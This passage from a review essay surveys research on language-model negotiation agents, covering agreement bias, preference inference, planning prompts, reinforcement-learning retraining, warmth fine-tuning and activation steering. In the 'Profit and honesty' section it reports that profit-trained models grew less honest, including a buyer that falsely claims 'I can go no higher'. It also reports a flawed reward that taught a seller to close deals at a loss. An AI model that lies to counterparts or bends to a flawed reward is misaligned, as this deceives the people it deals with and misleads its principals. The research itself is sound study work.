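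| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The safest conclusion is that the information helped buyers but not the sellers who received it.

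These scores cover only closed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the Qwen seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when it is informed, and the buyer's gain disappears. More deals failed when the seller was informed, although an agent that used its knowledge to please the buyer should have had fewer failures. But the rise could be chance, and it did not appear with DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also measured whether an agent's offers favoured what it thought the other side wanted:

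$$a = d_f \cdot (\hat{v}_f - 0.5)$$

For each term *f*, *d* is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants a higher value and −1 if it believes the counterpart wants a lower one. The offered value, *v̂*, is on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive score means the offer leans toward the counterpart's preference. Qwen sellers scored above zero, and Qwen buyers scored below zero.

Sellers' concessions were accommodation in the strict sense, because sellers got little in return. In the turns when agents conceded, their own gain, on the measure introduced at the start, was typically near zero or negative. When the two sides wanted different versions of a feature such as the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the car model or the interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

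A general wish to please is a weaker explanation, because the buyers had the same training. Qwen seems to have been soft specifically as a seller, as Qwen3-Max was in the supply-chain study. It may have learned that sellers should serve their customers, whether from human writing or from assistant training, which puts the model in a role much like a shop employee's. DeepSeek-R1 accommodated the other side in both roles, so a general wish to please fits it better.

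Some of the softness may also come from the instructions, which told both agents that "Making a deal is important!" and later in the talks urged them to converge.

### Agents that have to work it out

The informed agents usually described the other side's priorities correctly, but they had just read them in their instructions. This shows that they understood the information, but not that they could have found it out themselves. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work out each other's preferences during a negotiation.

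Agents from two model families negotiated in 160 pairs over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, each with five possible settings, and each side had a private table showing how many points every setting was worth. On one issue, both sides wanted the same setting, so they only had to notice this to gain from it.

The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of negotiations, after about six turns on average. But only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. The deals lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together, and 76.6% of them missed the best setting on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

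Pareto optimality is a very strict standard when there are 3,125 possible contracts, because a mistake on a single issue can make a contract fail. A more useful comparison is with a contract picked at random from those both sides would accept.

| Measure | Agents | Random acceptable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Combined value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best setting on the shared interest | 23.4% | 24.8% |

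The agents recovered a little of the available value, but they did no better than chance at finding the shared interest. A wish to please can't easily explain this failure, because giving the counterpart exactly what it wanted on that issue would also have been best for the agent. The agents must have failed to recognise what the other side wanted, or failed to act on it. A habit of choosing the middle setting on every issue would produce the same mistake.

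The researchers then gave a model the finished transcripts and asked what each side had wanted most. It was right 51.2% of the time when it read from a negotiator's position, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of the other side's minimum acceptable result were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale.

It also tended to assume that other people shared its priorities. When the researchers gave an outside reader the same preferences as the person it was judging, it identified that person's top priority 66.6% of the time. With the same transcript but opposite preferences, it was right 51.6% of the time. Accuracy was 52.5% when the person's messages had an assertive tone and 47.2% when the tone was more accommodating, so politeness may make a negotiator's priorities slightly harder to read.

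The same model answered all of these questions, no matter which model had negotiated. Its mistakes therefore don't show exactly what the negotiators believed. The poor deals are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a model's description of its beliefs.

### Forming a picture and using it

Agents seem to have trouble both working out what the counterpart wants and using that knowledge. Li and colleagues' agents often missed gains that required no sacrifice. In the car sales, supplying the missing information raised the two sides' combined score and brought the contracts closer to the best available ones, so missing knowledge accounts for some of the lost value. But sellers failed to use the information to claim more for themselves.

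Better knowledge was also only weakly correlated with better deals in Li and colleagues' experiment. Pairs whose priorities the reader identified more accurately lost 20.0% of the available value, compared with 21.3% for the others. The more accurately read pairs also found the shared interest more often, 26.7% of the time compared with 18.8%. These are only correlations, and some transcripts may have been easier to read because the agents had bargained better.

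### Pleasing the buyer or planning badly

An informed seller's free concessions could come from agreeableness or from poor planning. Suppose faster delivery costs a seller 2 and is worth 10 to the buyer. If the seller charges 6 more for it, each side gains 4. If the seller gives it away, the buyer gains 10 and the seller loses 2. The combined gain is 8 either way, so measuring only total value would not reveal the difference.

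A seller would give the delivery away if it wanted to please the buyer, but also if it meant to ask for a higher price later and forgot. In the car-sale results, the combined value was higher and the buyer was happier, but the seller gained nothing. This looks like a seller giving something away, but the results don't show why.

Ignorance of strategy is an unlikely explanation, because Cosentino and colleagues told informed sellers both what the buyer preferred and how to use that information. The advice was to treat the buyer's critical needs as leverage and never to give up anything the buyer valued without getting something in return. The sellers still made concessions without getting enough back. Either they couldn't apply the advice over many turns, or a habit of giving way was stronger than the instruction.

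In a second experiment, both agents had to write a short plan before every offer, naming something to give, something to demand and the exchange they wanted. The plans should have helped if agents were giving things away without thinking to ask for anything. But among informed agents, the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts came no closer to the best available ones. The sellers' average score rose slightly, from 0.440 to 0.463, which could be chance.

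In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment if the dealer would value its old car at $7,000. The seller offered free accessories but put the old car's value back at $5,000. Both agents demanded something in return, so neither was just being nice, but their plans worked against each other. This points to poor planning, but it isn't conclusive, because both sides used the template and any bargaining advantage could have cancelled out. An agreeable agent could also write down a demand and drop it as soon as the buyer objected.

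A better experiment would test the model with and without a live conversation. Researchers could first give it both sides' preferences and ask it to pick the contract that is best for the seller and still acceptable to the buyer. If it couldn't do this, the problem would be calculation. They could then ask it to write a full set of offers and replies in advance, for a program to carry out against a scripted buyer. If this plan earned a good price but the model conceded more when it faced the same buyer live, something about the live exchange would be causing the extra concessions. The cause could be a tendency to please the buyer or trouble keeping track of a long conversation. Varying only the buyer's expressions of disappointment would help separate the two.

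### Prompts that teach strategy

More elaborate help with planning has worked better than the exchange template. *PieArena* tested prompts that made an agent track what each side wanted and set goals and tactics for every round. Two copies of the same model bargained in a job negotiation, and the researchers measured what share of the largest possible combined gain they achieved. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%.

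| Model | Without planning prompts | With planning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The models that started lower gained about ten points, while GPT-5 gained one. The prompts therefore seem more likely to have given the models a strategy they lacked than to have freed them from a polite default, although GPT-5 had only four points left to gain. Claude Opus 4.5's low starting score also shows that a strong general model can be mediocre at a particular kind of negotiation.

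The table shows combined value, which an agreeable agent doesn't necessarily reduce. The planning prompts' effect on an agent's own share is less clear. In the property sale, GPT-5 took a somewhat larger share from the students when it had the prompts, but the difference could have been due to chance. When different models bargained with each other, the prompts helped weaker models catch up with stronger ones, especially in negotiations with several terms.

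Claude Sonnet 4.5's numerical accuracy also fell from 80.0% to 56.8% in negotiations with the extra text, perhaps because it had more to keep track of. The planning prompts may have worked better than the exchange template because they covered the whole negotiation instead of only the next trade, but this is a guess, since the two experiments used different models and tasks.

Whether a strategic prompt is worth using also depends on which agents other people choose. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, treats this as a game between the people who choose the agents. The agents divided a set of items that each side valued differently. The researchers treated each agent as a strategy, estimated how the agents did against each other, and looked for equilibria, in which nobody would gain by switching to a different agent.

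A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose principals can choose a soft agent or a tough one, and each pair has a surplus of 40 to divide. Two soft agents always settle and get 20 each. A tough agent always settles with a soft one and takes 28, leaving 12. Two tough agents settle only 40% of the time and average 8 each. If a fraction *p* of all agents are tough, the average earnings are

$$\text{tough: } 28 - 20p \qquad\qquad \text{soft: } 20 - 8p$$

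The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. A principal would earn more with a tough agent if the share of tough agents in the market were below that, and more with a soft agent if it were above, because a soft agent avoids so many failed deals. A third of the principals would therefore keep using soft agents even if everyone cared only about money, but a test in which those agents lost to every tough opponent would make choosing them look like a mistake.

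## Retraining experiments

Researchers have made language models much tougher bargainers by training them further on bargaining. More training can therefore remove any softness that assistant training leaves behind, but this doesn't show that assistant training caused it. Some of these experiments produced agreement bias without any reward for politeness, and others made models less honest as they became more profitable.

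### Why a cure doesn't reveal the cause

A prompt is text that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation, including the other side's latest plea. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each possible reply is. It can teach skills that are hard to write as instructions, such as how far to drop the price after a first refusal, and its effect doesn't depend on a sentence at the start of a long conversation.

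Retraining can change a model's skill, manner and honesty all at once, which makes the results harder to interpret. For example, one seller might accept low prices because preference training taught it to please, and another because it never learned to haggle. If training for profit raises the price each seller gets from 72 to 84, the improvement doesn't show which seller had which problem.

### Learning to hold out, then to close

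Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in the same environment they used for their Yale tournament. They call the starting models "base", but these appear to have already completed assistant training.

In the first stage, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained with each other, and the Qwen models learned to imitate a filtered set of these negotiations turn by turn. In the second stage, the Qwen models bargained against GPT-4.1 and were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They played each case eight times, and GRPO made the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers tested the models at every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training.

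Imitation raised the surplus share in every role and against both opponents, and roughly doubled it in most cases. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. Deal rates mostly fell after imitation and rose after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller closed 97.3% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1 at the start, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

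Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the first stage, imitation, taught the models to hold out for good terms, and the second, reinforcement learning, taught them to close deals. Whether holding out helped depended on the model. Before retraining, the 14B seller took an average of 39.4% of the surplus in completed deals, or about 38% across all negotiations, counting failed ones as zero. After imitation, sellers took at most 68% at any price level, but the 14B seller lost half its deals, so its overall average was at most 34%. Reinforcement learning raised that average to about 40%, slightly above where it started. Imitation helped the 8B buyer both get better terms and close more deals, raising its average share from about 12% to 28%.

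The 8B buyer also learned something more general than a set of prices from the imitation stage. After that stage, its share rose from 1.8% to 31.5% when it bargained with o3-mini over goods in the lowest price range. The examples it imitated came from DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through assistant training, so that training had not stopped DeepSeek-R1 from bargaining firmly when its instructions explained how.

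### A reward that favours closing at any price

In the second stage, a model could earn up to 1 point for well-formed commands, half a point for consistency (such as not accepting a worse offer than one it had refused), and 1 point for its share of the surplus. This reward was flawed because the surplus part was zero both when the talks failed and when the model made a deal at a loss.

The table applies this to the seller with a cost of 60. The reward in the last column subtracts losses, scaled by the distance between the two limits and cut off at −1.

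| Buyer's limit | Outcome | Seller's gain | Yale reward for the outcome | Reward that subtracts losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sale at 84 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | Sale at 55 | −5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 100 | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Sale at 50 | −10 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose 65% of buyers eventually make an offer that gives the seller a fifth of the surplus, and the rest never offer as much as 60. Under the Yale reward, a careless seller that accepts every final offer averages 0.65 × 0.2, or 0.13. A careful seller that checks its cost but wrongly refuses one good offer in twenty averages only 0.12. If each losing sale scored −1, the careless seller would average 0.13 − 0.35, or −0.22, and the careful one would still average 0.12.

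GRPO adds to the problem because it compares only attempts at the same case. When no worthwhile deal exists, all eight attempts score zero for the outcome, whether the seller leaves or sells at a loss. The model therefore learns nothing about leaving from the cases where leaving is right. It learns about prices only from cases where a good deal is possible, and in those cases closing is usually right.

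The 8B seller's results fit this reasoning. In 400 negotiations with o3-mini where no deal made sense, it sold at a loss 16 times before retraining, once after imitation training and 26 times after reinforcement learning. This is agreement bias, though the reward didn't cover politeness or anyone's approval. The 14B seller sold at a loss at most once in 400 negotiations at every stage, so the same flaw didn't harm both models equally.

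The flaw can't fully explain the lower surplus shares. When a good deal is available, zero is the right score for failing to reach one. The 8B buyer's average share still fell from about 28% to at most 20% during reinforcement learning, even though this part of the reward measured that share. Commands and consistency made up three-fifths of the maximum reward, and a quick, simple negotiation offers fewer chances to lose those points, which may have led the buyer to agree early.

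### Penalizing bad deals

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reward much like the one in the last column. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant as a buyer against an untrained copy that could not sell below its cost. The buyer scored 0 for walking away and −1 for making any offer above its budget or any deal when no worthwhile one existed.

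| Buyer | Surplus share per deal | Deal rate | Negotiations over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B before training | 23.9% | 73.4% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3 30B after training | 83.9% | 92.0% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 43.8% | 91.8% | 0% |

Some of this gain came from learning to beat one weak seller. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against itself. But it closed only 75% of possible deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91%.

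The buyer began to open with much lower offers within about 12 training steps. Sellers then refused, talks dragged on, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. Over the next ten steps, the buyer moderated its opening offers and closed more deals. Between steps 30 and 60, it became aggressive again while still reaching agreement about 90% of the time. The buyer became tough quickly, as one would expect if the model already had the ability and lacked only the inclination, but learning to be tough and still close deals took several times as long.

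One example suggests that the original weakness was partly a mistake. The untrained buyer's reasoning treated its $56 budget as a target. It opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. The trained buyer opened at $10 and bought the same product for $30.

The researchers' own test with a begging seller doesn't support their claim that this kind of training addresses the "artificial empathy" and excessive politeness of instruction-tuned models. When the seller begged, GPT-5.4's share fell only from 43.8% to 41.9%, while the trained buyer's fell from 83.9% to 69.9%. By that measure, the trained buyer was more susceptible to begging. GPT-5.4's share fell much further, to 13.9%, when the seller was insulting. The begging and insulting sellers may also have set tougher prices, so these differences can't be attributed to tone alone.

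In a follow-up study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller model that faced several possible buyers. The model learned to probe the buyers, find those who could pay more and close with them, which losing its politeness alone would not have taught it to do. It earned substantially more than leading commercial models.

### Profit and honesty

The trained buyer had a budget of $56, but it offered $30 and falsely told the seller, "I can go no higher." Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied this side effect of training directly. They trained Qwen3 8B to maximize its own profit in trades such as the bag of rice. In each round, both sides named a price at the same time and could send a message. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

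The researchers trained the model as a buyer, as a seller and in both roles, with two versions of the learning algorithm. Trained buyers who knew the seller's limit moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the surplus, or 18 in the running example. Trained sellers who knew the buyer's limit gained 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm. In the 47% case, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. The trained sellers also closed fewer deals, by 13 percentage points with one algorithm and 28 with the other, so reinforcement learning doesn't always push a model toward closing.

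Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the agents' honesty about their own limits. On its scale, 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading statements that were technically true, 2 withholding information, and 4 complete openness. Training lowered the buyers' honesty by about 0.35 points and the sellers' by 0.44 or 0.72, although nothing in the reward favoured lying. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave different absolute scores, but they also fell after training.

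Assistants may therefore hold back partly because they are honest. A seller who paid 60 can truthfully say "My price is 92", but the lie "I paid 85 for it myself" may be more persuasive. A model that avoids such lies would get worse prices even if it didn't care about pleasing the buyer. Consistent with this, when the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyers' price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what they wrote. The trained sellers kept their price advantage without messages, but in one condition their deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

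However, finished assistants were not very honest to begin with. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and told one side the other's limit. The informed agents scored only 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, yet they still got less of the surplus. An informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller took 29%, while the buyer who didn't know its cost took 70%. Informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more. Uninformed agents often opened with offers the other side couldn't accept, and ended up with the larger share. Honesty therefore can't explain why a model concedes too much when it is already misleading its counterpart.

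The experiment also can't show that the higher profits required lying, because the reward never penalized lying. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying to suppliers. A direct test would train one copy for profit alone and another for profit with a penalty for false statements. If the second copy earned nearly as much, that would mean honesty had not held the original model back.

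In at least one case, the model also stayed polite after the training. Once Qwen3 had learned to play both roles, it still wrote almost the same bland pleasantries, but its offers exceeded what the other side could accept.

### What people prefer in a bargain

Preference training doesn't have to favour agreement if the people giving their preferences are judging bargains. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* collected such judgments from 180 people, who compared pairs of negotiations between AI agents. The researchers used them to build a score for buyers and tested models in AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets that include monopolies, deceptive sellers and payment by instalments. The score is

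$$\text{MERIT} = 1.01\cdot\frac{P_{\text{limit}} - P}{P_{\text{limit}} - P_{\text{cost}}} + 0.88\cdot\frac{P_{\text{ask}} - P}{P_{\text{ask}} - P_{\text{cost}}} + 1.10\cdot A$$

*P* is the price paid, and the other prices are the buyer's limit, the seller's cost and the seller's first asking price. The first fraction is the buyer's share of the surplus, and the second is how far the buyer brought the price down. *A* measures how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices better than profit alone did.

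The researchers gave models feedback based on the score, in prompts and through fine-tuning, and report that both methods improved bargaining and raised deal rates. Some of the weakness can therefore be fixed without changing the weights. But higher deal rates are poor evidence of better bargaining, because the score has much the same flaw as the Yale reward. Suppose the seller's cost is 60, the first asking price is 120 and the buyer's limit is 100. Buying the right product at 80 scores 2.20. Buying it at 105 breaks the limit but still scores 1.33, because the first term can't fall below zero. If failed talks score zero, a buyer trained on this score would score higher by overpaying than by leaving.

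Even on this score, the model that closed deals most often did not rank first. Before any feedback, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest deal rate, 88.5%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score with 80.3%.

### Training models to be warm

All the experiments so far were attempts to make models better bargainers. The opposite approach is to make a model warmer and see whether it yields more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, did this with five models already trained as assistants, including GPT-4o and two Llama models. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, kept the content the same, and fine-tuned the models on the results.

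The warm models made more mistakes on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 when the user suggested a false answer, and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. General knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed in most models, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in a prompt had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent than the effect of retraining.

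The study later appeared in Nature. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives the study's final title, which says only that warmth training "can reduce accuracy".

These results make it more plausible that a warm manner could lead to concessions, since training on tone alone changed what the models asserted. A seller's agent trained this way might be more likely to give in when a buyer says he has just lost his job. The effect could be modest, though. In the earlier example, a seller had a 27% chance of accepting an offer of 80. If warmth raised that chance by 11 points, as much as it raised the error rate after a false suggestion, the offer the seller was equally likely to accept or refuse would fall from 84 to about 82.

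There is good reason to doubt that the effect would carry over to negotiation at all. As in the sycophancy studies, the models were dealing with their own users, and no money was at stake. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so warmth didn't weaken every kind of refusal. The training used imitation rather than preference comparisons, so any softness it produced would be a reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning as much as RLHF.

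### Adjusting politeness inside the model

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) came closer to a bargaining test in *From Passive to Persuasive*. They measured the average difference in a small Llama model's internal activity between cooperative and uncooperative messages, then added some of that difference to its activity while it wrote replies as a buyer. This method is called activation steering. Unlike retraining, it doesn't change the model's weights and can target one trait.

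The steered buyer made more indirect requests (37% against 24%) and used direct language less often (19% against 30%) than a buyer that was only prompted to bargain politely and well. Its agreement rate and prices mostly did not differ significantly from that buyer's. But in a separate set of 100 negotiations that the researchers used to choose the steering strength, agreements rose from 41% to 78% as they increased it.

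That rise may not reflect agreement bias, because the seller decided whether to accept, and the software detected agreement by looking for keywords in the seller's last message. In the longer negotiations, the researchers had also told the seller to be flexible with polite buyers and firm with rude ones. The example messages that defined the cooperative direction differed in price as well as tone, with the cooperative buyer suggesting about $70 and the uncooperative one insisting on $60. Without known limits for both sides, nobody could calculate how much surplus the buyer gave up.

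The warm and cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained would allow a cleaner test. They were trained from the same original models on the same conversations, with only the tone of the replies changed. Each could negotiate with the rule-based buyer from the test proposed earlier, and the difference between the prices they get would show how much warmth costs the principal.
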